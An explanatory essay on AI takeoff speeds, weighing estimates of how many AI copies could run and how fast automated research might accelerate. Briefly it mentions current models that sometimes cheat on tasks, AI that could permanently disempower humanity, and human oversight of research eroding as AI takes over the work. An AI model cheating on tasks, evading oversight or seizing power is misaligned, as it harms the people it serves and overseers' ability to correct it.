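# From sub-human to superhuman AI within a few years: how many copies could run, and how long there would be to act

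## What does the argument claim?

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) use "takeoff" to mean the period in which AI goes from doing part of human cognitive work to surpassing people at nearly all of it. Some argue that takeoff could last a few years or less, and that by its end there could be millions or even billions of AI systems, because trained systems are software and easy to copy. A takeoff that short would give governments and companies little time to put safety measures in place, and some of that time might pass while AI was still clearly worse than people at much of their work.

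Alan Turing presented an early version of the idea in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk on the BBC radio programme The '51 Society. Later authors quote the version by I. J. Good (1966), who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. This would lead to what Good called an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention that people need ever make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

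The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his book *Superintelligence* (2014), turned the explosion into a question of rates. *Superintelligence 6*, an online reading guide to the book, gives his equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the effort that goes into making a system smarter, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If the system does some of the work itself, optimization power grows as the system improves. Progress then speeds up unless recalcitrance grows at least as fast.

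*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) is the most prominent recent statement of the idea. Its 22 authors include Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, alongside academic researchers such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Their involvement shows that people inside the laboratories take the idea seriously, though it doesn't settle whether they are right. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less, and they call the evidence for one preliminary and sometimes mixed. Good began with a machine cleverer than anyone, but this paper begins with much less capable systems, which sometimes cheat on tasks and need human help yet already write most of the code at the companies that build them.

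### Training, inference and compute

A present-day AI model is a very large collection of numbers set by training. During training, a program gives the model text and other data, or tasks with checkable answers, and gradually adjusts the numbers to improve the model's outputs. Training a leading model can take three months or more. The finished numbers are stored in a file, which a company can load onto as many sets of chips as it can spare. Each running instance is a copy that works on its own task. Running a trained model is called inference.

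Both activities use compute, which the economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, describes as specialised chips together with the data centres and electricity that run them. A laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, research on stronger models and research on safety, and a chip used for one of these is not available for the others. The supply is growing fast, and according to Gan, the compute used for training has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s.

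Better methods get more out of the same chips, and they do so in two ways. Higher training efficiency means that a given amount of compute yields a more capable model. Higher inference efficiency means that a given amount of compute runs more copies of a model that is no cleverer than before. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, folded methods and machinery into one quantity, effective compute:

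effective compute in the largest training run = software quality × computation per dollar × dollars spent

A laboratory that doubles its spending, buys chips that do 1.5 times as much per dollar, and doubles the efficiency of its training methods has three times the physical compute and six times the effective compute. In the near term, forecasters worry more about AI that improves software, such as training methods, than about AI that improves chips, because a laboratory can use better software almost immediately, while better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

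Effective compute is a simplification. Davidson treats every better method as equivalent to more chips, and he assumes that some amount of computing, however enormous, would have been enough to train human-level AI with the ideas of 2020. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how a single measure of software quality should weigh running copies with less compute against making them more capable.

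### The five premises

In these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. Soon after AI can do part of human cognitive work, it will be able to do all of it.
2. Companies can copy a trained model, so human-level AI arrives as a large workforce at once.
3. That workforce speeds up AI research, so superhuman AI follows quickly.
4. Measures that work early stop working late.
5. So the time to act is short, and it may begin before superhuman AI is in sight.

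How soon "soon" is depends on how much harder the last tasks are to automate than the first ones. In 2023 Davidson found it plausible that AI able to do everything would need anywhere from ten times to a hundred million times the effective compute of AI able to do a fifth of cognitive work. Anyone who accepts premise 1 therefore needs to estimate how long it would take to get from partial to full automation.

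It is hard to dispute that AI models can be copied quickly. A human expert takes decades to raise and educate, whereas copying a model takes as long as loading a file. But every copy occupies chips, so premise 2 depends on how many copies could run at once, and how fast. Chan and colleagues describe a workforce equivalent to at least millions of top human researchers at a single company, provided that expert-level systems cost about as much to run as today's systems do. It is also unclear how much difference numbers and speed would make, since they concede that a very large number of mediocre researchers may be no substitute for one genius.

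Premise 3 is a version of Good's intelligence explosion in which a great many copies of roughly human-level AI do AI research, rather than one machine that outthinks everybody. They find better software, which makes the copies more capable or more numerous, and the larger workforce then finds further improvements. This feedback might make AI superhuman within months, but it could slow or stop because good ideas become harder to find, experiments need compute, and training runs take time no matter who plans them. Laboratories already hand much of their coding to AI, so it is also possible to look now for early signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

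Premise 4 is about institutions. Chan and colleagues point out that laws, institutions and physical defences can take years to develop, so a government that starts on them only when dangerous capabilities appear will finish too late. Some safeguards also weaken over time. Human oversight of a laboratory's research depends on people who understand it well enough to notice and correct faults, and those people may lose both the opportunity and the expertise to do so as AI takes over the work. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* makes the broader point that decisions would have to be made much faster than human institutions were built to make them. Still, it is doubtful that the premise holds for every measure. In cybersecurity, for instance, Chan and colleagues think that attack and defence might both move at the speed of AI and keep pace with each other.

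Premise 5 is really the conclusion. It concerns the window for measures, which is the time between the first evidence strong enough to act on and the point after which measures no longer work. Suppose that a law needs three years from first draft to enforcement, that takeoff takes two, and that the law is useless unless it is in force by the end of takeoff. Drafting then has to start a year before takeoff does, based on what much weaker systems can do. The practical questions are how long the window would last and whether anyone can lengthen it. The premises also don't all depend on one another. If the research feedback died out, premises 1 and 2 would still imply a very large human-level workforce within a short time, and institutions would still be under considerable pressure, though less than with the feedback.

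### Where takeoff starts and ends

People who accept all five premises can still quarrel about whether takeoff would be "fast", because they time different stretches of it.

Bostrom measured takeoff from human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence. He called it slow if it took decades or centuries, moderate if it took months or years, and fast if it took minutes to days.

Davidson chose an earlier starting point because he thought the more important disagreement was about the period before AI reaches human level. He measures the time from when AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks to when it could readily automate all of them. A cognitive task is any part of a job that a person could do remotely or does with the brain, so diagnosing a leak counts as part of a plumber's job, but turning the wrench does not. He weights each task by what people earned from it in 2020. "Readily"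 means that organisations would find the necessary changes to their workflow profitable and could make them within a year if they prioritised them. "Automate" means that there is enough compute to run copies in place of everyone who does the task. Davidson calls the 20% threshold fairly arbitrary. A single success such as self-driving cars might be enough to reach 5%, and by 50% AI might already be transforming the economy. AI that could automate 20% would add roughly $10 trillion a year to world output if companies used it wherever it was profitable.

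A third timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The first milestone in its *AI Futures Model* (2025) is the Automated Coder, an AI that can replace the entire coding staff of a leading AI project. A later milestone is top-expert-dominating AI, which is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. Gan reports that the group estimates 1.5 years between the two at full speed, meaning with no regulation and with the laboratory's usual division of compute. The group also forecasts a further milestone, artificial superintelligence, whose lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional. Readers of the group's figures therefore need to check whether the end point is top-expert-dominating AI or superintelligence.

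Davidson's interval ends about where Bostrom's begins. The Automated Coder probably arrives within Davidson's interval, though the definitions don't guarantee it, and the AI Futures Project's interval ends at the level its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) calls artificial general intelligence (AGI). Debates go wrong when people confuse these intervals. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 2*, a forum essay directed at Bostrom, dismisses as absurd the idea that research could take AI from clearly sub-human to obviously superhuman levels in days or hours, because scientific projects don't move that quickly. This is a strong objection to anyone who makes that claim, but Bostrom's takeoff scale starts at human level, so a takeoff of a few days on that scale is compatible with many years of slow progress beforehand.

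Takeoff can also be timed with economic measures. In the *Takeoff speeds report*, the first part of his full study, Davidson distinguishes the takeoff of AI's capabilities from the takeoff of its impact on the world, and notes that regulation or scarce equipment could delay the impact while capabilities kept advancing. He cites a definition by the AI researcher Paul Christiano that refers only to impact. By that definition, takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year.

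An invented timeline shows how far the verdicts can diverge.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Start of year 1 | AI could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks |
| Years 4 to 7 | World output doubles over the four years |
| Middle of year 7 | An Automated Coder replaces the coding staff of a leading laboratory |
| 1 January, year 9 | AI could readily automate 100% of cognitive tasks |
| 3 January, year 9 | AI matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks |
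| 6 January, year 9 | AI is far beyond the best humans at virtually all of them |
| Year 10 | World output doubles within a single year |

Everyone in this example agrees on the events, but they measure the takeoff's speed differently. It lasts eight years by Davidson's measure, which counts as slow because it is longer than in four-fifths of the runs of his 2023 simulation. Christiano would also call it slow. It lasts a year and a half by the AI Futures Project's measure, close to what the group expects. By Bostrom's measure it lasts five days, which puts it in his fastest category.

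A government that waited for proof of human-level AI would have five days to act before superintelligence. Even that may be too late, because Davidson believes that AI able to automate all cognitive work could very likely disempower humanity permanently if it were so inclined. A government that acted on the first economic signs would have most of a decade, but it would have to rely on evidence about systems that could not yet do four-fifths of what people do.

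## How many copies could run at once, and how fast?

Chips limit the size of the workforce in premise 2, and forecasters have estimated that size in two ways. Some start from the computing power used to train a model and calculate how many copies the same chips could run. Others take the amount of text a company's models can produce in a day and divide it by the amount needed to replace one person's day of work. Published estimates range from about twenty thousand to several hundred million.

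Some estimates count copies and others count researcher-equivalents, and the two are easy to confuse. A researcher-equivalent is the amount of AI work that replaces one full-time human researcher. A copy that works ten times as fast as a person, 24 hours a day instead of eight, would count as thirty researcher-equivalents if its work were as good. A slow or careless copy could count as less than one.

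### Counting by training compute

Training a model takes vastly more computing power than running one copy, so a company that has just finished a training run has enough chips to run a great many copies. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky estimated that whoever built the first human-level AI could use the computing power used to train it to run several hundred million copies for about a year each.

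Karnofsky counts in FLOP, the elementary arithmetic operations that chips perform. He assumed that training the system would take 10³⁰ FLOP and that running one copy would take 10¹⁴ FLOP per second:

10³⁰ FLOP ÷ 10¹⁴ FLOP per second = 10¹⁶ seconds of running time

10¹⁶ seconds ÷ (3.15 × 10⁷ seconds per year) ≈ 320 million years of running time

This is a total amount of running time, so the number of copies that could run at once depends on how long the training run lasted. If training took a year, the same chips could run about 320 million copies at once, for as long as the company kept the chips on. If training took 100 days, the company must have used more chips, which could run about 1.2 billion copies at once. Both figures assume that chips get as much done when running models as when training them, but they usually get less done when running them.

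Both inputs are estimates that Karnofsky took from a report by Ajeya Cotra, who used the human brain and other biological comparisons to forecast how much computing human-level AI would need. He picked values that fit an arrival around 2036. He assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing in Cotra's central estimate. With her central figure, the computing used for training could run about 30 million copies instead of 320 million.

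The estimate depends on human-level AI needing an enormous amount of compute to train but little to run. If developers trained such a system with a hundred times less compute, and each copy still took the same amount to run, the count would drop to about 3 million. Karnofsky noted that his numbers would be larger if human-level AI arrived later, so by the same logic an earlier arrival would tend to make them smaller.

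Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, uses the same idea with a nearer date. His essay *The Adolescence of Technology* describes a "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields. The resources used to train it can run millions of instances, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He says this matches the projected sizes of computing clusters by about 2027, but he doesn't show a calculation. At those speeds, millions of copies would do as much work as tens or hundreds of millions of people, which brings his estimate closer to Karnofsky's hundreds of millions of copies. Elsewhere in the essay, Amodei asks readers to imagine a country of 50 million geniuses.

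### Counting by tokens

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Counting by tokens lets researchers use measurements of existing models instead of guessing at the computing power of the brain. The method comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), Epoch's Denain, Ho and Sevilla tried to estimate how many workers OpenAI's chips could replace on tasks that its models could already do.

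They estimated OpenAI's daily supply of tokens in two ways, from its chips and from its customers' usage. Press reports suggested that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 480,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, for running models, enough for around 10²⁵ FLOP a day. GPT-5, its leading model at the time, probably needed between 100 and 600 billion FLOP per token, so the chips could produce roughly 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day. Customers were sending about 4 billion ChatGPT messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens a message and adding a quarter for outside software that uses the models gives 20 trillion tokens a day. Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens a day.

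The number of tokens equivalent to a day of human work is harder to estimate. People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, and at that rate OpenAI would have 80 million digital workers. But a GPT-5 token may be worth less than a token of human thought, so Denain, Ho and Sevilla also looked at software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests AI models and has timed people on the same tasks. GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. On that basis, a working day would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, and OpenAI would have only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Their overall median estimate was 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

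Chan and colleagues apply the method to AI research. They take a round 10¹³ tokens a day for OpenAI alone and 5 × 10⁵ tokens for one researcher-day:

10¹³ tokens per day ÷ (5 × 10⁵ tokens per researcher-day) = 2 × 10⁷ researcher-equivalents

They allow for the tokens per researcher-day to be about ten times higher or lower, which gives a range of 2 million to 200 million around their central estimate of 20 million.

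The figure of 500,000 tokens comes from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, where models wrote that much on average in runs of up to eight hours. The models might need far more tokens to match what a good researcher achieves in a day, and perhaps no amount would be enough. The estimate therefore depends on the proviso that expert-level AI costs about as much to run as today's systems. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI gives for GPT-5's output, the estimate implies that AI could do a top researcher's day of work for $5.

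The result is in researcher-equivalents, and the number of copies could be much smaller. If each copy writes 50 tokens a second without pause, it writes 4.3 million tokens a day, about as many as Chan and colleagues allow for nearly nine researchers. About 2.3 million such copies would use up OpenAI's entire supply of tokens. Each would be working around the clock at about three times human speed.

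Estimates of how many AI workers the same chips could run can differ greatly depending on whether they are based on token output or on the brain's computing power. Epoch AI notes that if a human-level worker took 10¹⁵ FLOP per second to run, a common estimate for the brain, OpenAI's chips could support only about 100,000 workers, compared with 7 million when counting by tokens. Existing models evidently need much less computing than a brain for the tasks they can do, but nobody knows whether that will also be true of the tasks they can't do yet.

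An earlier token count by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a higher number. In *From AGI to Superintelligence*, part of his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness, he assumed that by 2027 there would be tens of millions of chips equivalent to the A100, an older Nvidia model, each costing about $1 an hour. At the prices of the time, $1 bought 33,000 tokens, so the chips would produce roughly a trillion tokens an hour. He guessed that people think at 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour, which made the chips equivalent to about 200 million people working day and night, or 100 million if half the chips went to experiments.

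Aschenbrenner's supply of 24 trillion tokens a day is only about 2.4 times what Chan and colleagues assume. Most of the disagreement comes from how many tokens they count as a day of human work. Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute gives 48,000 in eight hours, about a tenth of Chan and colleagues' figure. He offered that rate only as a rough order of magnitude, based on a person's inner monologue.

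| Estimate | Supply | Needed per worker | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | 10³⁰ FLOP, once | 10¹⁴ FLOP per second | about 320 million copies for a year |
| Amodei | the chips that trained the model | not stated | millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed |
| Aschenbrenner | 24 trillion tokens a day | 48,000 tokens per eight hours | 100 to 200 million people working day and night |
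| Epoch AI | 19 trillion tokens a day | 240,000 to 8 million tokens per eight hours | 7 million workers (400,000 to 300 million) |
| Chan and colleagues | 10 trillion tokens a day | 500,000 tokens per eight hours | 20 million researchers (2 to 200 million) |

### Trading copies for speed and thinking time

A company with a fixed stock of chips can choose what kind of workforce to run. It can run many slow copies or fewer fast ones, and it can let each copy think briefly or at length about each task. Two simple relations connect these choices:

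tokens per day = number of copies × tokens per second per copy × 86,400

tasks finished per day = tokens per day ÷ tokens per task

If a company halves the number of copies running on its chips, each copy runs faster but not twice as fast, so together they finish fewer tasks. To produce a token, a chip has to read the numbers that make up the model from memory, and a single reading can serve many copies at once. When fewer copies share each reading, each copy gets its next token sooner, but the chip produces fewer tokens in total.

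Aschenbrenner cites an estimate by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt that a company can replace k³ copies with a single copy that runs k² times as fast. With k = 5, one copy running 25 times as fast replaces 125 copies, and total output falls to a fifth. In theory this works even for k of 100 or more. At k = 100, one copy running 10,000 times as fast would replace a million.

Aschenbrenner concludes from this that a company could run about a million automated researchers at 100 times human speed. The number looks too high by his own assumptions. He starts from 100 million human-equivalents and supposes that models already run at five times human speed, which makes 20 million copies. Dividing the number of copies by 125 to make each one 25 times faster leaves 160,000, each running at 125 times human speed. Their output would be 20 million human-equivalents, a fifth of the original,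 as Steinhardt's formula requires.

Better software can also make copies faster without reducing how many can run. Aschenbrenner's example is Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which came about a year after the original GPT-4, ran about ten times as fast, and did about as well on reasoning tests. It is a separate question how much a copy doing research would gain from thinking a hundred times as fast if its experiments still take days.

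Thinking time works differently, because it can change what a model is able to do at all. Since late 2024 the leading developers have sold "reasoning" models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord offers a rule of thumb for the exchange:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of training + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

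According to one rule, a tenfold increase in the tokens a model uses on a task improves its performance about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute, so using 100 times as many tokens is about as good as having 25 times the training compute. The gain varies, and Ord thinks long reasoning helps most where someone can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming, and on tasks that also take people a long time. Many techniques stop helping beyond some point, but OpenAI has shown its o3 model making use of 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model.

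A company could therefore have a few copies think for a long time about the hardest problems and leave routine work to many faster ones. Any estimate of the number of copies is based on a certain amount of thinking per task. If each task takes ten times as much thinking, the copies complete a tenth as many tasks.

### Would the first human-level systems be scarce?

Ord uses this to argue against the large numbers. When developers improved models mainly by enlarging the training run, they paid for the improvement once and could then run as many copies as their chips allowed. Improving results through longer reasoning adds to the cost of every task. If reaching human level takes 100 times as much inference per task, the developer can use the new model for only 1% as many tasks. For a while, human-level AI might cost more than the people it could replace. Ord sees a benefit in this, because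 safety researchers could study such systems, and world leaders could see them demonstrated, before there were enough of them to transform society. GovAI's technical report *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* also lists fewer simultaneous copies and more expensive first human-level systems among the possible effects.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, worked through an example in *Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs*. OpenAI was spending about $5 billion a year on compute, or $570,000 an hour. If spending tripled every year, it would reach about $15 million an hour in three years. Greenblatt supposed that a top human expert costs $300 an hour, that AI of the same quality at first costs ten times as much, and that AI puts in four times as many hours as a person:

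($15 million per hour ÷ $300 per hour) ÷ 10 × 4 = 20,000 human-equivalents

This is a thousandth of the central estimate by Chan and colleagues, although Greenblatt assumes a larger budget. The gap comes from the assumed price of the work. Eight hours of expert-level AI work cost $24,000 in his example, but only $5 if 500,000 tokens at GPT-5's price are enough. Neither figure was measured on expert-level AI, because nobody has yet built a system that matches top researchers in all their work.

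Greenblatt doesn't expect the shortage to last. When he wrote, GPT-4o mini cost about a hundredth as much as GPT-4 had, and he judged it to be perhaps as capable overall. OpenAI had trained it about a year and a half after GPT-4, so efficiency had improved roughly twentyfold a year. If efficiency improved fiftyfold a year once AI was helping with the research, the 20,000 would become a million within a year. He thought the period of real scarcity might last three months or less.

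Past prices support the direction of this reply, but the speed is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. Chan and colleagues cite yearly declines of between 9-fold and 900-fold in the price of a fixed level of capability, depending on the level chosen, and attribute a substantial part of the decline to better software. At the slower of these rates, Greenblatt's 20,000 human-equivalents would grow to a million in about 21 months, and at the faster rate in about seven. For the shortage to last three months or less, AI would therefore probably have to speed up its own improvement, which is the subject of premise 3.

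Ord's later essay, *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, found moderate evidence that the cost of AI's work per hour of human work replaced was rising at the frontier. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord pointed out that METR's well-known graphs of rising time horizons leave out what the work costs. If each new model succeeds at longer tasks only by spending far more per hour of human work replaced, time horizons could keep rising while the systems became too expensive to use.

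A reply published by Redwood Research came to the opposite conclusion. It compared the cost of AI with the cost of a person doing the same task. This ratio had not risen across successive leading models when measured at the task length where each model succeeds half the time. Among the tasks that models completed, the ratio was no higher for longer tasks than for shorter ones. Even with AI spending on each task capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons doubled about every three months.

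Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separated two reasons for rising bills: a model may use more computing than before for the same task, or it may be doing a larger task. Only the first would make human-level AI scarce. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts Ord's point that harder tasks often take more steps, and that developers can't spread this cost over many users as they can with training. But it also finds that the cost of any fixed capability falls fast, so a task that is expensive when a model first manages it doesn't stay expensive for long.

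Models have been much cheaper than people on the tasks they can already do. In October 2025 Epoch AI estimated that an hour of debugging cost $50 to $100 if a software engineer did it and $1 to $10 if GPT-5 did. This makes a long period of expensive human-level AI less plausible. A short one is still possible, because the figures cover tasks that models can already do, and the last skills AI acquires may be the ones that need the most computation.

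Greenblatt points out that by the time expert-level AI is plentiful, its owner could probably spend more on thinking time for each task and run a small number of substantially superhuman copies. A period when human-level AI is scarce would then give people less warning than it seems to, because cheap human-level AI and expensive superhuman AI might arrive together.

### From millions to billions

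A billion researcher-equivalents would be 50 times the central estimate by Chan and colleagues and five times the top of their range. Growth in computing power could close part of the gap. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's spending on compute rose from $6 billion in mid-2024 to $13 billion in mid-2025. If a dollar also buys 1.3 to 1.5 times as much computing each year, as forecasters commonly assume, the company's computing power roughly triples every year.

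| Growth in computing power | Time to grow 50-fold | 20 million after two years |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles every year | 5.6 years | 80 million |
| Triples every year | 3.6 years | 180 million |
| Doubles every six months | 2.8 years | 320 million |

Even the fastest of these rates, Gan's for training compute, would not take a single company from 20 million copies to a billion during a two-year takeoff, and the spending behind these rates may slow down. The calculation also assumes that each copy will need the same amount of computing as now, although developers could well use some of the extra computing for larger models or longer reasoning. To reach a billion sooner, a company would need more efficient software or a much larger share of the world's chips.

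Karnofsky expected AI copies to research how to run more copies with the same computing power, and to earn money to buy or rent more hardware. He thought this could quickly take their number into the billions. But renting only moves chips from one user to another, so the number of copies worldwide still depends on how many chips factories have delivered and how efficiently the software uses them.

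Jason Li's report for Epoch AI, *How many AI agents could run on the AI chips shipped through 2027?* (October 2026), estimates how many agents, or copies that carry out multi-step tasks, that worldwide supply could run at once. He bases the estimate on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips use to hold a model and the text it is working on. Li finds that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models, which anyone can download and which need less memory.

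Li counts agents running at the same moment, so his numbers are not directly comparable with researcher-equivalents. If each agent wrote 50 tokens a second around the clock, and a researcher's day of work took 500,000 tokens, the frontier agents would equal between 285 million and 1.5 billion researchers. On those assumptions, a billion is at the upper end of what all the world's AI chips could support by the end of 2027, provided that human-level AI costs no more to run than today's frontier models and that nobody needs the chips for training. Tens of millions is a better guess for one company, and it might run far fewer in the first months. A billion copies of a weaker, cheaper AI would be much easier to run.

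### The survey on digital minds

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, collected expert forecasts of how fast a population of AI systems might grow, though for a different purpose. In February and March 2025, they surveyed 67 people, including philosophers, AI researchers and professional forecasters, about digital minds, which they defined as computer systems capable of subjective experience. They asked how long after the creation of the first digital mind the combined welfare capacity of all digital minds would match that of various numbers of people. Welfare capacity means the capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally.

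| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median | Mean, leaving out "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 year | 12.9 years |
| 1 million humans | 2 years | 33.2 years |
| 1 billion humans | 5 years | 89.2 years |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 years | 497.6 years |

The means are so much higher because a few respondents expected growth to take centuries or longer. Taken at face value, the medians imply that the population would grow a thousandfold between the second year and the fifth, or about tenfold a year, which is faster than chips alone have grown. One explanation respondents gave also counts gains in software: the computing used for training was growing 4.6-fold a year and the efficiency of algorithms threefold, which multiply to almost fourteenfold a year.

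Respondents also reasoned, as Karnofsky did, that whoever can afford to train one such system will have the chips to run many. Some argued that even a trillion digital minds might be feasible, since at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second each they would need 10²⁷ FLOP per second in total. That is nearly nine million times what Epoch AI thought OpenAI had for running models in late 2025. Others expected weak demand, shortages of energy and capital, regulation or public opposition to hold the numbers down.

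Caviola and Saad told respondents to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system created by 2040, though the median respondent put the chance of digital minds existing by then at only 40%. They also warn that people who find digital minds likely or important were probably overrepresented. Their scale also doesn't measure work. A system that did nothing useful could count as many people if it had a very rich inner life, and a billion capable AI researchers that felt nothing would add nothing to the total.

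## What difference would numbers and speed make?

If a company had 20 million AI researchers, the central estimate by Chan and colleagues, it would have thousands of them for each of its human researchers, but its research would almost certainly not go thousands of times faster. An AI workforce can surpass a human one by having more workers, faster workers or better workers, which correspond to collective, speed and quality superintelligence in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. More workers can do more separate tasks at once, faster workers can finish a chain of steps sooner, and better workers can do things that any number of weaker ones would get wrong.

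Suppose a research project takes one person 100 days. They spend 70 days on work that a team could split up, such as reading papers and writing separate pieces of code, and 10 days on thinking in which each step depends on the one before. They spend the other 20 days waiting for experiments that have to run one after another, because each result determines what to try next.

| Who does the project | Work a team can split | Thinking in sequence | Experiments | Total |
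|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person | 70 days | 10 days | 20 days | 100 days |
| 1,000 copies at human speed | under 2 hours | 10 days | 20 days | about 30 days |
| One copy at ten times human speed | 7 days | 1 day | 20 days | 28 days |
| 1,000 copies at ten times human speed | minutes | 1 day | 20 days | about 21 days |
| The same copies, but with better judgement, so that they need half the experiments | minutes | 1 day | 10 days | about 11 days |

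A million copies at human speed would also need about 30 days. Computer scientists call this limit Amdahl's law: if a share s of a job has to happen in sequence, extra workers can make the whole job at most 1/s times as fast. Here s is 0.3, so the limit is about 3.3 times.

One fast copy beats the thousand slower ones because speed also shortens the thinking, but it doesn't shorten the experiments. Amodei gives the same warning about his estimate of 10 to 100 times human speed, since the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may hold the copies back. This matters more in some fields than in others, because a clinical trial is mostly waiting and a mathematical proof may involve almost none.

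### Where extra copies stop helping

The standard economic models of research assume that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a constant proportion, however many there already are. Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026) that this is implausible for very large numbers of researchers, and makes the full case in *The Bounded Parallelizability of R&D*. A company that doubles everything that goes into a factory can at least double its output by repeating the same process, but a second research team that repeats the first team's work adds no new discovery.

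Trammell gives the example of a factory that wants to make robots faster or more cheaply. However many of today's engineers join the team, the factory won't be twice as productive ten minutes later. They have to find possible improvements, put them into practice and test them, probably over several rounds. With an accurate simulator of the production line they could run many tests at once, but somebody has to build the simulator first. His model therefore puts a ceiling on the effort that counts:

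effective research effort = the smaller of (a) the research effort available and (b) the research effort that current tools can put to use at once

Trammell calls the tools that raise this ceiling "parallelization technology". One example is Anthropic's agent teams, software that coordinates many AI agents on a single project. He believes that in the past the ceiling has usually limited progress less than a shortage of researchers has. Automated research could make the ceiling the bigger limit. If the tools improve at least as quickly as the AI workforce grows, the ceiling never limits progress. If they improve more slowly than the workforce grows but faster than the technology it is working on, progress still explodes, but takes longer. If they improve only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may speed up progress without making it accelerate indefinitely.

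Chan and colleagues argue that numbers matter because AI progress would probably slow dramatically if there were a tenth as many human researchers, or if they worked at a tenth of the speed. That seems right, but it is evidence about workforces of hundreds or thousands. Losing nine-tenths of a team can do great harm even if making it a thousand times larger would hardly help. Trammell has no estimate of the limit on what extra researchers can add either. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measuring how far each group gets in a fixed time.

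Theoretical work can be as hard to divide as experiments. *How to parallelize inherently serial theory work*, a forum discussion about AI safety research, discusses researcher Nate Soares's claim that some of the most important theory needs one person to think for several years in a row. His examples are Einstein's general relativity and Alexander Grothendieck's simplification of algebraic geometry. For work like this, running faster would help far more than running more copies. A copy running at 100 times human speed could do five years of work, at 2,000 hours a year, in about 100 hours, or a little over four days, if it were capable of the work.

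There may also be a minimum time for one generation of AI to produce the next, which Ord (2026) considers particularly likely in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. If so, progress would speed up as machines replaced people, then settle at a very fast but steady exponential rate.

Even when researchers can divide the work, they may duplicate it. Suppose 100 researchers each pick one of 100 promising ideas at random. On average they will try only about 63 different ideas, because some will make the same choice. Copies of one model might do worse, since they are likely to favour the same ideas. A manager could cover all 100 by assigning one idea to each copy, but another 100 copies would help only if there were other useful work for them to do.

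Coordination also gets harder as the workforce grows. Ten workers can form 45 pairs, and a million can form about 500 billion, so they can't all keep up with one another's results. A person or program has to decide who needs to know what. Trammell counts this among the tasks that better tools would have to do.

### Copies that make the same mistakes

People in a group can correct one another's errors because they don't all make the same ones. If 11 people independently answer a yes-or-no question, and each has a 70% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If 11 copies of an AI each have the same 70% chance but always make the same mistakes, their majority will be right only 70% of the time. Real copies fall somewhere in between, because they may see different information and their answers are somewhat random.

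Trammell considers this a severe limitation of today's models. He suggests that Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins would have. Copies of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 would have the same problem even if each were as clever as Einstein. He doesn't expect the limitation to be permanent. Developers can change an artificial neural network far more easily than anyone can change a brain, so further training might eventually make AI teams think in more varied ways than human teams. A company could also mix models from different developers, although Amodei points out that developers across the industry use broadly the same training techniques.

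### Many mediocre researchers or one excellent one?

Large numbers of copies can make up for low ability when success is easy to recognise. If one attempt at a problem has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 5,000 independent attempts give a 99% chance that at least one works. This is a good way to look for faster code, because a computer can time every version. Extra copies would be little help in choosing a research programme if none of them could tell a good choice from a bad one, and no help with a problem that no attempt has any chance of solving.

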